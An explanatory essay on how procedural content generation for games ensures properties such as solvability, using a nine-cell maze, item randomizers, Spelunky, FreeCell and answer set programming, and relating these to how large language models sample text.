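# Guaranteeing properties of generated output: what procedural content generation for games teaches about large generative models

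## What it means to guarantee a property of generated content

Procedural content generation (PCG) is the creation of game content by a program instead of by hand. In *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues (2011) define content as everything that affects play, including terrain, maps, levels, stories, dialogue, quests, rules and weapons, but excluding the game engine and the behaviour of computer-controlled characters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Games*, Yannakakis and Togelius (2025) use a wider definition that includes camera settings, reward schedules and some character behaviour, though most research papers still concern levels and maps.

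One early reason for generating content was to save memory. *Elite*, a 1984 space trading game, fitted hundreds of star systems into a few tens of kilobytes by storing each planet as a handful of numbers and expanding them when needed. Reducing cost is a more important reason now, since artists and level designers are expensive and players expect ever larger worlds. A program can also keep generating content indefinitely, which makes endless games possible, and it may produce designs that no human designer would have tried.

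Such a program can also produce rubbish. *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation* (Smith and Mateas, 2011), which proposes stating the requirements in a logic language and having a solver produce the content, mentions an unsolvable puzzle, a nonsensical story and, worse, level data or game logic that crashes the engine. During development a designer can look through the results and throw the bad ones away, but nobody does that when the program runs during play. *Runtime Evaluation of Procedural Content Generation in an Endless Runner Game* (Kar, 2026) describes a game that generates ground just ahead of a player who is always moving forward. A new stretch can look acceptable on screen and still block the way, so Kar sends two software agents ahead of the player to inspect it.

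A failure is also more serious when the player needs the content that failed. The shooter *Borderlands* generates random weapons, many of them useless, but the player can drop those. Togelius and colleagues call such content optional. They say that necessary content, such as a dungeon the player has to cross, must always be correct.

Smith and Mateas also define a generator as the program that produces content, an artifact as one piece of its output, and the design space as the set of all artifacts the generator can produce. The programmer usually writes a procedure that determines the design space without ever listing its contents. They add that a designer often learns what counts as a failure only after looking at many artifacts.

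### A maze with nine cells

A design space small enough to count can illustrate these ideas. Each level is a three-by-three grid. The player starts in the top-left cell (S) and has to reach the exit at the bottom right (E), moving up, down, left or right through open cells. The start and exit are always open, and each of the other seven cells is either open or a wall.

```
S  a  b
c  m  d
e  f  E
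```

Seven cells with two states each give 2⁷ = 128 grids. We can count the grids that have a path by splitting them by the state of the centre cell, m.

If m is a wall, only two routes remain, the upper one through a, b and d and the lower one through c, e and f. The upper route is open in 8 grids, because the three cells of the lower route can then take any of 2³ combinations. The lower route is likewise open in 8. One grid has both routes open and is counted twice, so 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 grids have an open route.

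If m is open, the player needs a way into the centre and a way out of it. The start touches only a and c, and both touch the centre, so at least one of them must be open, which is true in 3 of their 4 combinations. The same holds for d and f at the exit. Cells b and e no longer affect whether a path exists, so they can take any of their 4 combinations. That gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 grids.

Altogether 51 grids have a path and 77 do not.

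A specification states what an artifact must be like, precisely enough for a machine to apply. For a maze, one specification is that at least one sequence of legal moves leads from the start to the exit. A level that meets it is solvable. A checker is a procedure that decides whether a given artifact meets the specification. The maze needs only a short one, which marks the start, then repeatedly marks every open cell next to a marked cell until there are no new cells to mark. It accepts the maze if the exit is marked.

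A checker is sound if it accepts only artifacts that meet the specification, and complete if it accepts all of them. Cruder checkers for the maze can have either quality without the other:

| Checker | Grids accepted | Of these, with a path | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark cells outward from the start | 51 | 51 | yes | yes |
| Accept if at most one cell is a wall | 8 | 8 | yes | no |
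| Accept if at least three of the seven cells are open | 99 | 51 | no | yes |
| Mark cells outward, diagonal steps allowed | 92 | 51 | no | yes |

A programmer who had misunderstood how the character moves would write the checker with diagonal steps. It is correct for a game that allows diagonal movement, but in this one it accepts 41 grids that trap the player. Proving that the code meets the programmer's own specification would not expose the error, because the specification itself is wrong.

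Soundness and completeness also apply to generators. A program that always opens a, b and d and tosses a coin for each of the other four cells can emit 16 grids, all solvable. It is sound but incomplete, because it never produces the other 35 solvable grids. A program that tosses a coin for all seven cells is complete but unsound. Completeness matters because a sound generator can still be useless, as when it emits the fully open grid every time. Completeness can also be hard to establish. Togelius and colleagues point out that when a program builds levels from a compact code, such as a list of desired properties, some good levels may correspond to no code, and there is no simple way to find out whether this is the case.

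### Requirements and scores

Having a path is a hard constraint, a yes-or-no requirement that every accepted artifact must meet, whereas a score is a number to increase. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025), a collection of twelve generation tasks, combines the two. Each artifact receives a number between 0 and 1 for how close it comes to passing, and it passes only at 1. If the criterion is a maze that takes at least 20 steps to solve, a 15-step maze earns partial credit but fails. Partial credit lets programs that improve their output gradually identify which of two failed artifacts is closer to passing.

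A badly chosen score can rank an unsolvable maze above a solvable one. Suppose we score the small maze by counting its open cells. The grid whose only walls are d and f has five of its seven cells open, but no path reaches the exit. It still scores higher than a grid where only a, b and d are open, which has a path to the exit but scores three.

For many kinds of output, a slightly flawed result is nearly as good as a correct one. *Deep Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2020) gives the example of a generated picture of a car whose front and back wheels do not match. The mismatch may annoy the viewer, but the picture still shows a car. A game level whose final door has no matching key, however, is essentially worthless until somebody repairs it. *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)* (2017) attributes the difference to how people use the output. They look at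 images and listen to music, but they have to operate a game, so an attractive level that nobody can finish is not a good level. The same paper groups text mostly with images, which was reasonable for prose but does not fit program code, which somebody will run.

### Three claims that sound alike

A studio that says its mazes "have a path" could mean that one maze has a path, that every maze its generator produces has one, or that 98% of the mazes it tried had one. Each claim needs different evidence.

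A path through a single level proves that the level can be completed, and anyone can replay it to check. In larger games the proof usually comes from a reference agent, a program that plays the level to show that it can be completed. Many studies use A\*, a search algorithm that explores possible moves, most promising first. If the agent finishes, the level is solvable under the rules the agent played by. If it fails, the level may still be solvable, unless the search was exhaustive. A separate word, "playable", is therefore useful for a level that passed a given study's completion test. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows only that a level suits the hypothetical player built into the evaluation, which in their *Super Mario* task is an A\* agent, not a person.

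A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a claim about every artifact a generator can emit, and so about its whole design space. For the maze, one can check such a claim by listing all 128 grids. For anything larger, the evidence has to come from how the generator works, as with the program that always opens a, b and d. Another general method is to test each artifact with a sound checker and release only those that pass. Everything released then has the property, however bad the generator is, but the program may take a long time to release anything.

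Figures from samples are the most common in the literature and the easiest to overinterpret. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two typical ones. An A\* agent with up to five attempts per level solved 88.4% of 250 levels from MarioGPT, a language model that writes *Super Mario* levels. In a system that assembles survival-horror levels from a library of reviewed parts, 95.47% of 6,000 attempts ended in a successfully repaired level that then ran without anomalies in simulation. The two percentages are not comparable, because the first describes unrepaired model output and the second describes a whole pipeline, including repair.

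The maze shows that a generator with a high success rate may still have many broken artifacts in its design space. If a program opens each of the seven cells with probability 0.91, about 98% of its grids will have a path, but it can still produce all 128 possible grids, 77 of which are broken. Researchers who study generators use the term expressive range for what a generator can make (its design space) together with what it tends to make (its bias). *Preliminary Poetics of Procedural Generation in Games* quotes this definition from Gillian Smith. Sampling measures the bias. A player who meets twenty of these grids in a row has only about a two-in-three chance of finding them all solvable (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Even a sample with no failures doesn't prove that the generator never fails, since one that fails 3% of the time will still produce 100 good artifacts in a row about one time in twenty.

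Lecturers at Georgia Tech (2018) taught that content generated during play cannot be tested thoroughly and that statistical sampling is the best one can do. This is true if one can only run the generator and observe its output, but it is too pessimistic if the designer controls the procedure or can check each artifact before the player sees it.

### Language models as generators

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates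 this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary, in which "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a segment for each token that is as long as the token's probability.

A language model is therefore a generator in the sense above, with a design space that nobody wrote down. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) observes, every string of tokens has some chance of appearing. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Like the maze program that opens cells with probability 0.91, the model can produce nearly anything, and training has only made some outputs rare. Rare events become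 likely over a long text. By Aboulalaâ's arithmetic, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one.

Most systems remove the least probable tokens before each draw, which shrinks the design space. But this cut is based on probability, and high probability, in Aboulalaâ's words, means "typical, not correct", so it can easily leave in a common mistake and may remove an unusual right answer. Constrained decoding bases the cut on a specification instead. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes it as giving probability zero to every token that would prevent the text from matching a required pattern.

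Luo and colleagues describe four ways to impose the conditions for play on game content: build them into the construction procedure, check for them during search, learn them (imperfectly) from examples, or repair the content afterwards. To get from the 128 grids to the 51, one can lay down a corridor before placing any walls, discard grids until one passes, train a model on grids that work, or open a gap in a grid that does not. All four methods require someone to define a path. Smith and Mateas listed properties that their logic language could not practically capture, including the result of running an arbitrary program, and thought that often only human inspection could judge something like beauty or fun. Much of what people now ask of language models is more like those properties than like a path through a grid. Which of the four methods still work when the output is text, code or advice?

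## Construction rules, forgiving game rules and generate-and-test, 1980 to 2011

The oldest of these methods builds the requirement into the construction procedure. *Rogue*, the 1980 dungeon game that gave the roguelike genre its name, generates a new dungeon for every attempt. Each level has nine rooms in three rows of three, a few of which are reduced to corridor junctions. The program picks a room at random and digs a corridor to a neighbouring room that is not yet connected. It keeps digging from connected rooms to unconnected neighbours until every room is connected, then adds a few more corridors to give the player some choice of route.

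The procedure cannot leave a room cut off. Every new corridor starts in a room that already belongs to the connected group, so the group stays connected as it grows, and it stops growing only when it contains all nine rooms. Programmers call a statement like "all rooms dug so far are connected" an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. Nine rooms in a three-by-three grid have twelve pairs of neighbours, and connecting all the rooms takes at least eight corridors. Only 192 of the 495 ways to choose eight corridors from the twelve connect every room, so a program that chose eight at random would fail more than half the time.

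Many maze programs work in the same way, with cells in place of rooms. They start with walls between all the cells and repeatedly open a wall between a cell that is already in the maze and one that is not. The result is a spanning tree, a network with exactly one route between any two cells. On a three-by-three grid, a program that picks each wall at random from all those it may open can produce all 192 spanning trees and nothing else.

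Adding a corridor cannot disconnect a dungeon, so *Rogue* can dig extra corridors without checking anything. Steps that add obstacles are riskier. In *Anza Island*, Compton, Smith and Mateas discuss an island generator whose terrain step could make too many or too few mountains, so a later step had to redistribute the heights. They warn that when a generator needs many such corrections, one may undo another.

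A generator that runs once and never tests its output is called constructive. Togelius, Justinussen and Hartzen, in *Compositional procedural content generation*, argue that it is hard to write one that is both varied and safe. They suspect this is why designers had used constructive methods only for optional content, or for content they had tested exhaustively, as with *Elite*. *Rogue* is a counterexample, because the player has to cross its dungeons and nobody tests them first. But it is easy to keep rooms connected, and much harder when some doors are locked.

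### Keys that must not end up behind their own locks

An item randomizer is a program, usually a fan's modification of an existing game, that shuffles where items are hidden. In adventure games such as *The Legend of Zelda*, some items open the way to new areas. Johnson, Trahan and colleagues give the example of a hammer that smashes rocks in *Evaluation of Algorithms for Randomizing Key Item Locations in Game Worlds*. If the program hides the hammer under a rock, or hides another item there that the player needs to get to the hammer, nobody can finish the game.

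They describe the world as a graph, in which each connection has a rule stating which items the player needs to pass. Randomizer developers had already worked out several ways to fill such a graph, mostly in code comments and online chats, and Johnson and colleagues wrote them down formally. Random fill puts every item in a random place, checks whether the game can be completed and starts again if not. Forward fill begins with an empty inventory, puts a random item somewhere the player can already reach, adds it to the inventory and repeats. Assumed fill works in the opposite direction:

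1. Give the player all the key items, in an imaginary inventory.
2. Take one item out at random.
3. Work out which places the player can reach with the items still in the inventory. If an item placed earlier lies within reach, count it as collected and search again, until nothing new turns up.
4. Put the item from step 2 in a random empty place within reach.
5. Go back to step 2 until the inventory is empty.

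For example, a small world might have three hiding places: a meadow that is open from the start, a cave that needs the hammer and an island that needs a boat. The player needs both items to win. The hammer and boat can be hidden in separate places in six ways, but the player can win in only two of them: with the hammer in the meadow and the boat in the cave, or with the boat in the meadow and the hammer on the island.

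Suppose assumed fill takes out the hammer first. The player still has the boat and can reach the meadow and the island, but not the cave, so the hammer cannot end up behind its own rock. Say it goes to the island. The program then takes out the boat. The player now has nothing and can reach only the meadow, so the boat goes there. If the hammer had gone to the meadow instead, the search in step 3 would have found it and opened the cave, and the boat would have gone there. Both outcomes can be completed, and so can both outcomes when the boat comes out first.

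A finished run is always valid because the player can collect the items in the reverse of the order in which the program placed them. The program placed the last item where a player with an empty inventory can get it, the second-to-last where a player holding the last one can get it, and so on back to the first, by which time the player has everything. This argument assumes that the player never loses an item and can always walk back. Johnson and colleagues allow one-way passages, and their search counts every place that can be reached from the start. It could therefore treat an item at the bottom of a drop and a door at the top as both available, although a player who has jumped down may never get back to the door.

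A run may also fail to finish. If we add a lamp that the player needs only at the end, three items have to fit in three places. If the program draws the lamp first and puts it in the meadow, the player will have nowhere to find a first tool, and the program will eventually be left with an item and no empty place within reach. Across all the cases, assumed fill succeeds in two runs out of three in this world, while random fill and forward fill succeed in only one.

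Real game worlds have more spare places for items. Johnson and colleagues generated five worlds of increasing complexity, with 26 to 143 places for 5 to 30 items, and ran each algorithm 100,000 times on each world. They estimated the time to a valid result by dividing the time for one run by the success rate.

| | Random fill | Forward fill | Assumed fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, world 1 | 85.9% | 0% | 0% |
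| Failed runs, world 4 | 99.945% | 0% | 0% |
| Failed runs, world 5 | 99.885% | 0.725% | 0.002% |
| Expected time, world 1 | 0.26 ms | 0.27 ms | 0.75 ms |
| Expected time, world 4 | 1,357 ms | 5.2 ms | 26.8 ms |
| Expected time, world 5 | 696 ms | 9.7 ms | 64.0 ms |

Two failures in 100,000 are few, but they show that assumed fill alone is not a guarantee. Johnson and colleagues considered adding a check for dead ends but decided that rerunning the occasional failure would take less work. Combined with a final completion test, rerunning is enough to guarantee whatever the program releases.

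The algorithms also differ in which valid worlds they favour. Forward fill tends to put key items near the start of the game, because the player can reach only those locations when the fill begins. Random fill discards invalid placements without changing the relative chances of the valid ones, so if all placements were equally likely before the test, all valid ones are equally likely after it. The *Super Metroid* randomizer DASH uses random fill for this reason. According to DASH's *Verified Fill*, it places a few items in early locations, scatters the rest and uses a solver to verify the result, "out of a desire to maximize randomness".

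### Giving the player a way around mistakes

A designer can also change the game so that a flawed level does less harm. *Spelunky*, Derek Yu's game about exploring caves, builds each level from sixteen rooms in a four-by-four grid. The program starts in a random room of the top row and draws a path, moving sideways four times out of five and down one time in five, or whenever it hits the edge. When the next move would take the path below the bottom row, the program places the exit. Brown explains in *How and Why Spelunky Makes its Own Levels* that every room on the path has openings to the left and right. Where the path drops, the upper room also has an opening in its floor and the lower room has one in its ceiling. Yu (2016) explains in *EXPLORER.GMK* that the path never has to climb because a drop is simpler to generate than a climbable route.

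The program then fills in each room. Kazemi, in *Spelunky Generator Lessons*, shows that each type of room typically has 8 to 16 handmade templates of 10 by 8 tiles. Some tiles are fixed and others are random, such as a tile that is solid half the time. A template may also contain slots for smaller obstacles, which have their own random tiles. The program adds traps and monsters last.

Sources disagree about whether these details can block the path. Smith, Butler and Popović write in *Quantifying over Play* that they can, and that the player's ropes and bombs then "virtually guarantee" a solution. Brown says the main path never requires ropes or bombs. PC Gamer's *Spelunky and the City of Gold* (2009) also reports that the basic layout is always passable, but adds that random hazards can make some sections ridiculously hard. Yu told the magazine that the tools give the player "a bit of insurance".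 On either account, they let the player get past obstacles that the path planner did not account for.

Ropes and bombs offer limited protection against getting stuck, because the player starts with four of each and has sixteen levels to get through. The magazine's reviewer could recall getting stuck only once or twice in 1,233 attempts, and thought it was avoidable each time. Bombs also make generation easier away from the main path since, as Yu points out, a program can safely create completely walled-off areas if the player can blast a way in.

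In the nine-cell maze, a player without bombs can cross 51 of the 128 grids. One bomb, which removes one wall, raises this to 110, and two raise it to 127, all but the grid in which every cell is a wall. With three bombs the player can cross every grid, because the shortest route passes through only three cells between start and exit. Every maze is then guaranteed to be crossable, even if the generator places walls by tossing coins, so nobody needs to check its output. But the guarantee holds for only one maze at a time, so a player with three bombs for ten mazes may run out.

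FreeCell also has rules that help the player, but the player cannot get more help when a deal turns out badly. In this card game, all 52 cards lie face up in eight columns, and the player has to move them to four piles, one per suit, in order from ace to king. Four free cells can each hold one card while the player rearranges the columns. Keller, in *FreeCell*, credits the game to Paul Alfille, who wrote the first version in 1978 by changing one rule of the older Baker's Game. He let players stack cards in alternating colours instead of by suit, which made nearly every deal winnable.

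Jim Horne's version of FreeCell for Microsoft Windows came with 32,000 numbered deals, and its help file included the sentence "It is believed (although not proven) that every game is winnable." Bodlaender disproved the general claim by constructing a starting position that nobody can win, but this did not settle whether the program's own deals were winnable. In August 1994 Dave Ring began recruiting volunteers to solve all of them, giving each person a hundred at a time. More than a hundred people took part, and by April 1995 they had solved every deal except number 11982.

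As with any level, only an exhaustive search can prove a deal impossible. At least eight programs, most of them designed to search exhaustively, have failed to solve deal 11982, and Keller is confident that nobody can win it. Someone once reported a solution, but that person had been playing Baker's Game, and the moves were valid only under its rules.

Blake and Gent (2019), in *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games*, ran a general solver on large samples of random deals and varied the number of free cells. Their results look much like those for the maze with bombs:

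| Bombs or free cells | Mazes the player can cross | FreeCell deals the player can win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 85.9% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.36% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.9989% |

The maze reaches 100% because its size limits how bad a grid can be, while FreeCell with four cells only comes close. At Blake and Gent's rate, a set of 32,000 random deals has roughly a 30% chance of including at least one unwinnable deal, so Horne was a little unlucky that his did. Microsoft extended the set to a million deals in 2001, and eight of those were unwinnable.

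Keller says that the deals come from an ordinary random number generator, and rejects the persistent legend that Microsoft built them backwards from a solved game to make sure they could all be won. Smith and colleagues do describe a generator that works this way, for the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*. It starts from the solved position, searches backwards for a distant one and presents that to the player as the start, so every puzzle it makes has a solution.

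### Drawing until one passes

Horne could also have run a solver on each of the 32,000 deals before release and dropped any that it could not solve. In their 2011 taxonomy of content generation, Togelius and colleagues call this generate-and-test and contrast it with constructive methods. A generate-and-test program produces a candidate and tests it. If the candidate fails, the program discards all or part of it and tries again.

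They also separate generation during development from generation during play. During development a program may run all night, but during play it has to be fast and take a predictable time. How reliable the program needs to be depends on whether the content is necessary, which varies by game, since the same dungeon can be compulsory in one and optional in another. In a game that relies on visual realism, one badly generated plant may spoil the illusion even though players don't need it. Necessary content also has to be about as difficult as the rest of the game, so a solvable level may still be unacceptable if only an expert could finish it.

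If a fraction p of candidates pass, generate-and-test needs 1/p draws on average. For random grids in the nine-cell maze, that is 128/51, or about 2.5. The number of draws has no upper limit, however, and about one time in 160 the first ten grids will all fail. A game that cannot wait can stop after a fixed number of draws and use a handmade level instead.

The number of draws needed rises sharply when many things have to be right at once. Suppose a dungeon consists of ten of these grids, with the exit of each leading to the start of the next. If the program draws all ten together and discards them all when any one fails, it needs (128/51)¹⁰, or about 9,900, draws of the whole dungeon, which is about 99,000 grids. If it tests each grid separately and redraws only the ones that fail, it produces exactly the same kind of dungeon with about 25 grids.

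Testing parts separately works here because whether one grid has a path does not depend on the others. But in a randomizer, whether the cave is a good place for the hammer depends on where the boat is, so random fill has to test the whole world, and in Johnson and colleagues' fourth world it would need about 1,800 attempts. Designers can still test parts separately when they are nearly independent. Togelius and colleagues describe a platform game that assembles its level from short segments just ahead of the player. Several small programs called critics estimate the difficulty of each new stretch, and the game regenerates any stretch they reject.

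### Searching with a score

Plain generate-and-test discards failed candidates without using them to guide later attempts. Search-based generation, the main subject of Togelius and colleagues' survey, scores each candidate and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Most of the systems they cover use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly replaces the worst with randomly changed or combined copies of the best.

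This can find good levels that random draws would almost never produce, but it doesn't guarantee a valid one. Suppose a designer wants mazes with as many walls as possible and gives one point per wall, plus four points if there is a path. The best possible maze has three open cells on a path and four walls, and scores 8. The grid with all seven cells walled in scores 7. Opening any one cell lowers the score to 6, and it doesn't rise above 7 until all three cells of a path are open. A search that changes one cell at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave the solid grid, even though the best maze under this score is solvable.

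A larger bonus for having a path would not help, since the search never reaches a level that receives it. Randomly changing several cells at once might help, but nobody can predict how long that will take. Togelius and colleagues note that, except in a few very simple cases, there is no proof that such algorithms eventually find the best result. The algorithms therefore guarantee neither a finishing time nor a good enough level. Some of the systems in the survey ran for days and others took less than a second. A designer can test the best level found and release it only if it passes, which makes the output sound but may leave nothing to release.

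Optional content can tolerate this. *Galactic Arms Race*, a multiplayer space game, evolves its weapons while people play, and scores each weapon by how often players fire it compared with how long they carry it unused. A bad weapon does little harm to the game because players stop using it.

For necessary content, one remedy is to score validity and quality separately. The feasible-infeasible two-population (FI-2Pop) algorithm keeps valid and invalid candidates in separate populations. It scores the valid ones on quality and the invalid ones on how close they are to becoming valid, and moves offspring to whichever population they belong in. Togelius and colleagues describe a level generator by Sorenson and Pasquier that uses this algorithm. The generator first checks, for example, that all areas of a level connect properly, and sends levels that fail to the invalid population. It then scores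 the valid levels on difficulty, giving the highest scores to moderately challenging ones.

In the walled-in maze, a natural score for the invalid population is the number of bombs a player would need. The solid block needs three. Opening suitable cells one at a time lowers the number to two, then one, then zero, so each step towards a path now counts as progress. The grid with exactly three open cells enters the valid population, where the program can reward it for its walls. The invalid grids were worth keeping because some of them are one change away from a good maze. This approach requires a measure of how broken a candidate is, which is much less obvious for a FreeCell deal than for a maze.

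### Programs that play the level

A short procedure can decide whether a maze has a path through it. In a platform game, whether a level can be completed depends on how far the character can jump and where the enemies are at that moment, so the practical test is often to have a reference agent play the level. Togelius and colleagues call this simulation-based evaluation, and it can measure quality as well as validity. In one of their earlier projects, a neural network trained to imitate a particular person's driving drove each candidate racing track, and the program scored the track on the car's progress and speed. Thorough simulation may take too long for a game that generates levels during play.

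The developers of the platform game *Cloudberry Kingdom* put the agent inside the generator. According to Smith and colleagues, the program calls the agent repeatedly during construction and builds the level around a successful run, placing platforms just within the agent's expected path and deadly obstacles just outside it. Shaker and colleagues used a similar strategy to adapt levels of *Infinite Mario Bros*, a *Super Mario* clone from 2006, to an estimate of how much fun a given player would have.

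Fisher, the lead programmer of *Cloudberry Kingdom*, lists three requirements for such a generator in an article translated into Chinese as *解析程序生成平台游戏关卡的设计条件*. A player must be able to finish the level, must want to, and must find it neither too easy nor too hard. Fisher considers each requirement easy to meet on its own, but meeting all three together a big problem. The agent shows that the level can be finished, at least by a player who can match its timing. A critic writing for the trade site Game Developer complained that each level had only one solution, especially at high difficulty, and that this discouraged newcomers. In other games, the agent's run may be only one of many possible runs, and some of the others may be shortcuts that the designer never wanted.

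Togelius, Justinussen and Hartzen proposed that an inner program guarantee the basic properties while an outer one searches for the rest, and they built a dungeon generator to try this. Its evolutionary algorithm adjusts 17 numbers rather than the map itself, including the size of the dungeon, the positions of the entrance and exit and the number of traps. It passes these to a logic solver, which returns only dungeons that the player can get through alive. Two agents then play up to twenty of these dungeons. One runs straight for the exit, while the other avoids traps and monsters where it can, and the score is higher when the careful agent takes less damage than the reckless one. If no dungeon fits the 17 numbers, the solver returns nothing and the score is zero.

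## Stating constraints and letting a solver generate, 2008 to 2012

The logic solver in this dungeon builder runs programs written in a logic language called answer set programming (ASP). The programmer states what may be guessed, what follows from the guesses and what must not happen, and the solver finds all the results that fit. A few people had already used ASP to generate things, including music with Anton (2008) and maps for the strategy game *Warzone 2100* with Diorama, which two ASP programmers wrote in their spare time. In 2011 Smith and Mateas proposed this as a general approach, in which the designer describes the design space and leaves the procedure to the solver.

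Their reason was that designers keep changing their minds. In a generate-and-test program, the generating code and the testing code together determine the design space. Some new requirements need only a small change to the test, but a new way of representing levels can mean rewriting both parts. If the programmer has stated only what a level must be like, a new requirement usually means adding a few statements without changing the search algorithm.

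### The small maze as a logic program

Adam Smith showed how little code this takes in *A Map Generation Speedrun with Answer Set Programming* (2011), a tutorial on the blog of his research group, the Expressive Intelligence Studio (EIS) at Santa Cruz. The program below adapts his to the nine-cell maze and to the current syntax of Clingo, a widely used solver.

```
#const width = 3.
dim(1..width).
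step(1,0; -1,0; 0,1; 0,-1).
start(1,1).   finish(width,width).

% choice rule
{ open(X,Y) : dim(X), dim(Y) }.

% deductive rules
reachable(X,Y) :- start(X,Y), open(X,Y).
reachable(X+DX,Y+DY) :- reachable(X,Y), step(DX,DY),
                        open(X+DX,Y+DY).
complete :- finish(X,Y), reachable(X,Y).

% integrity constraint
:- not complete.
```

The opening lines are facts: the grid is three cells wide, a step goes one cell up, down, left or right, and the start and finish are in opposite corners.

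A choice rule, written in braces, lists things that may or may not be true. Here any combination of the nine cells may be open. With only this rule and the facts, the program would have 2⁹ = 512 results, since the start and finish can now be open or closed like any other cell.

Deductive rules state what follows from a guess. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The start is reachable if it is open, and any other open cell is reachable if it is one step from a reachable cell. This is the same idea as marking cells outward from the start, but the programmer doesn't specify the order or when to stop.

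An integrity constraint has nothing to the left of the `:-`. It forbids every result in which the condition on the right is true, so `:- not complete.` rules out all mazes whose exit the player cannot reach.

The solver returns answer sets, each of which lists everything that is true in one permitted result. One of them contains `open(1,1)`, `open(2,1)`, `open(3,1)`, `open(3,2)` and `open(3,3)`, along with `reachable` for the same five cells and `complete`. It describes the grid in which only a, b and d are open besides the start and the exit. Once the solver has guessed the open cells, the other rules determine everything else, so each valid grid appears in exactly one answer set. The program has 51 answer sets, one for each of the 51 grids mentioned earlier. Hardin's *A069325* (2002), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the same count.

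Small edits to the program change the whole design space. Adding `:- open(2,2).` forces the centre to be a wall and leaves 15 grids. Changing the width to 4 gives 3,828 valid grids, and a width of 5 gives 1,225,194, according to OEIS's *A359575*. Among grids with the two corners open, the share with a path falls from 40% at width 3 to 23% at width 4 and 15% at width 5. A program that draws random grids would therefore need more attempts to find a valid one as the width grows, while the logic program still produces all and only the valid grids.

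It is sound and complete with respect to what the programmer wrote, which may differ from what the programmer meant. In the tutorial, for example, Smith wanted 21-by-21 maps that nobody could cross in fewer than 42 steps. The rules forbid any map whose exit the player can reach by step 42, so they also exclude maps whose shortest crossing takes exactly 42 steps. Every generated map still meets Smith's stated requirement, but the generator is slightly incomplete.

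If no result satisfies the constraints, the solver proves that none exists. In the nine-cell maze, the shortest path is always four steps long. A designer who asked for a path of at least five steps would learn that no such maze exists, whereas a thousand failed random draws would not prove this. Smith and Mateas used a solver in this way to prove that the shortest solution to a certain kind of maze cannot exceed a certain length.

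The same rules can also check a person's work. If a designer lists the open cells as facts and removes the choice rule, the maze program becomes a checker for that one maze. Anton used a set of Renaissance composition rules both to write music and to find errors in music that somebody else had written, with messages such as "middle note of triad doubled".

### Rejecting a maze before it is finished

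ASP solvers first replace each rule that contains variables with all its concrete cases, which is called grounding. The rule about stepping to a neighbouring cell becomes 24 cases, one for each direction across each of the 12 borders between cells. The solver then makes one guess at a time and works out the consequences of each. A programmer can still imagine that it guesses a whole maze, works out the maze's properties and throws it away if it breaks a constraint.

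Suppose the solver has made a and c walls. These are the only cells next to the start, so no path can exist, whatever the other five cells are. The solver abandons the attempt, ruling out 2⁵ = 32 grids without building any of them. Generate-and-test would have to build each one in full to find that it fails.

The solver also records the combination that made the attempt fail, called a nogood. Here it would be "a and c are both walls". Whenever a is a wall after that, the solver immediately opens c. A second nogood, "d and f are both walls", does the same at the exit. Together these two cover 56 of the 77 broken grids. Seven combinations of three walls, such as b, m and e, cover the rest. A real solver may also find longer combinations, but these nine are enough to describe every way the maze can fail.

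The evolutionary algorithms of the previous section lack this information, because they receive only a score for each complete candidate, and the score does not show which walls lowered it. However, the scoring code can be any program, including a neural network or a simulation of the game, whereas a solver needs the requirements written in its input language.

Smith and Mateas do not promise that a solver will be faster. For the nine-cell maze it would probably be slower, because random sampling succeeds after two or three attempts. Rejecting partial artifacts saves time when valid results are rare and a few early choices can make a result invalid.

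### Refraction: three tools, each built twice

*Refraction*, a puzzle game that teaches fractions, with half a million plays, provided a harder test. The player places pieces on a ten-by-ten grid to guide laser beams to stranded spaceships, each of which needs a particular fraction of full power. Benders turn a beam by 90 degrees. Splitters divide a beam into two or three equal beams, and combiners add beams if their fractions have the same denominator. Expanders rewrite a beam's fraction, for example 1/2 as 3/6, so that its denominator matches that of another beam and the two can be combined.

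The developers wanted puzzles that suited each player's progress. A beginner's puzzle had to be solvable with the pieces and arithmetic the beginner already knew, and to look as tidy as the handmade levels. In *A Case Study of Expressively Constrainable Level Design Automation Tools*, Smith, Andersen and colleagues (2012) divided the work into three tasks and built a tool for each twice, first in the general-purpose language Java and then in ASP.

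Mission generation decides which pieces the intended solution uses and how the beams connect them, but not where the pieces go. The designer supplies the sums the player should carry out, such as 1/4 + 1/4, and the number of benders, obstacles and decoy pieces. The Java tool was a constructive program with seven steps. It turned the sums into fragments of a network, joined fragments where the result of one sum could feed another, and then added targets, expanders, benders, decoys and obstacles.

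Grid embedding means finding a position and orientation for every piece in such a network. The Java tool used depth-first search, placing one piece at a time along the beams and backing up whenever it got stuck. In principle, it would always find a layout if one existed.

Puzzle solving takes a finished puzzle and looks for any arrangement of the player's pieces that powers every ship. It is harder than embedding because the program has no network to follow. The Java tool again used depth-first search. The ASP version guesses a position for each piece, deduces where the beams go and what power they carry, and forbids overlapping pieces and ships with the wrong power, all without specifying how to search.

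| | Mission generation | Grid embedding | Puzzle solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java code | 1,145 lines | 987 lines | 988 lines |
| ASP code | 194 lines | 75 lines | 83 lines |
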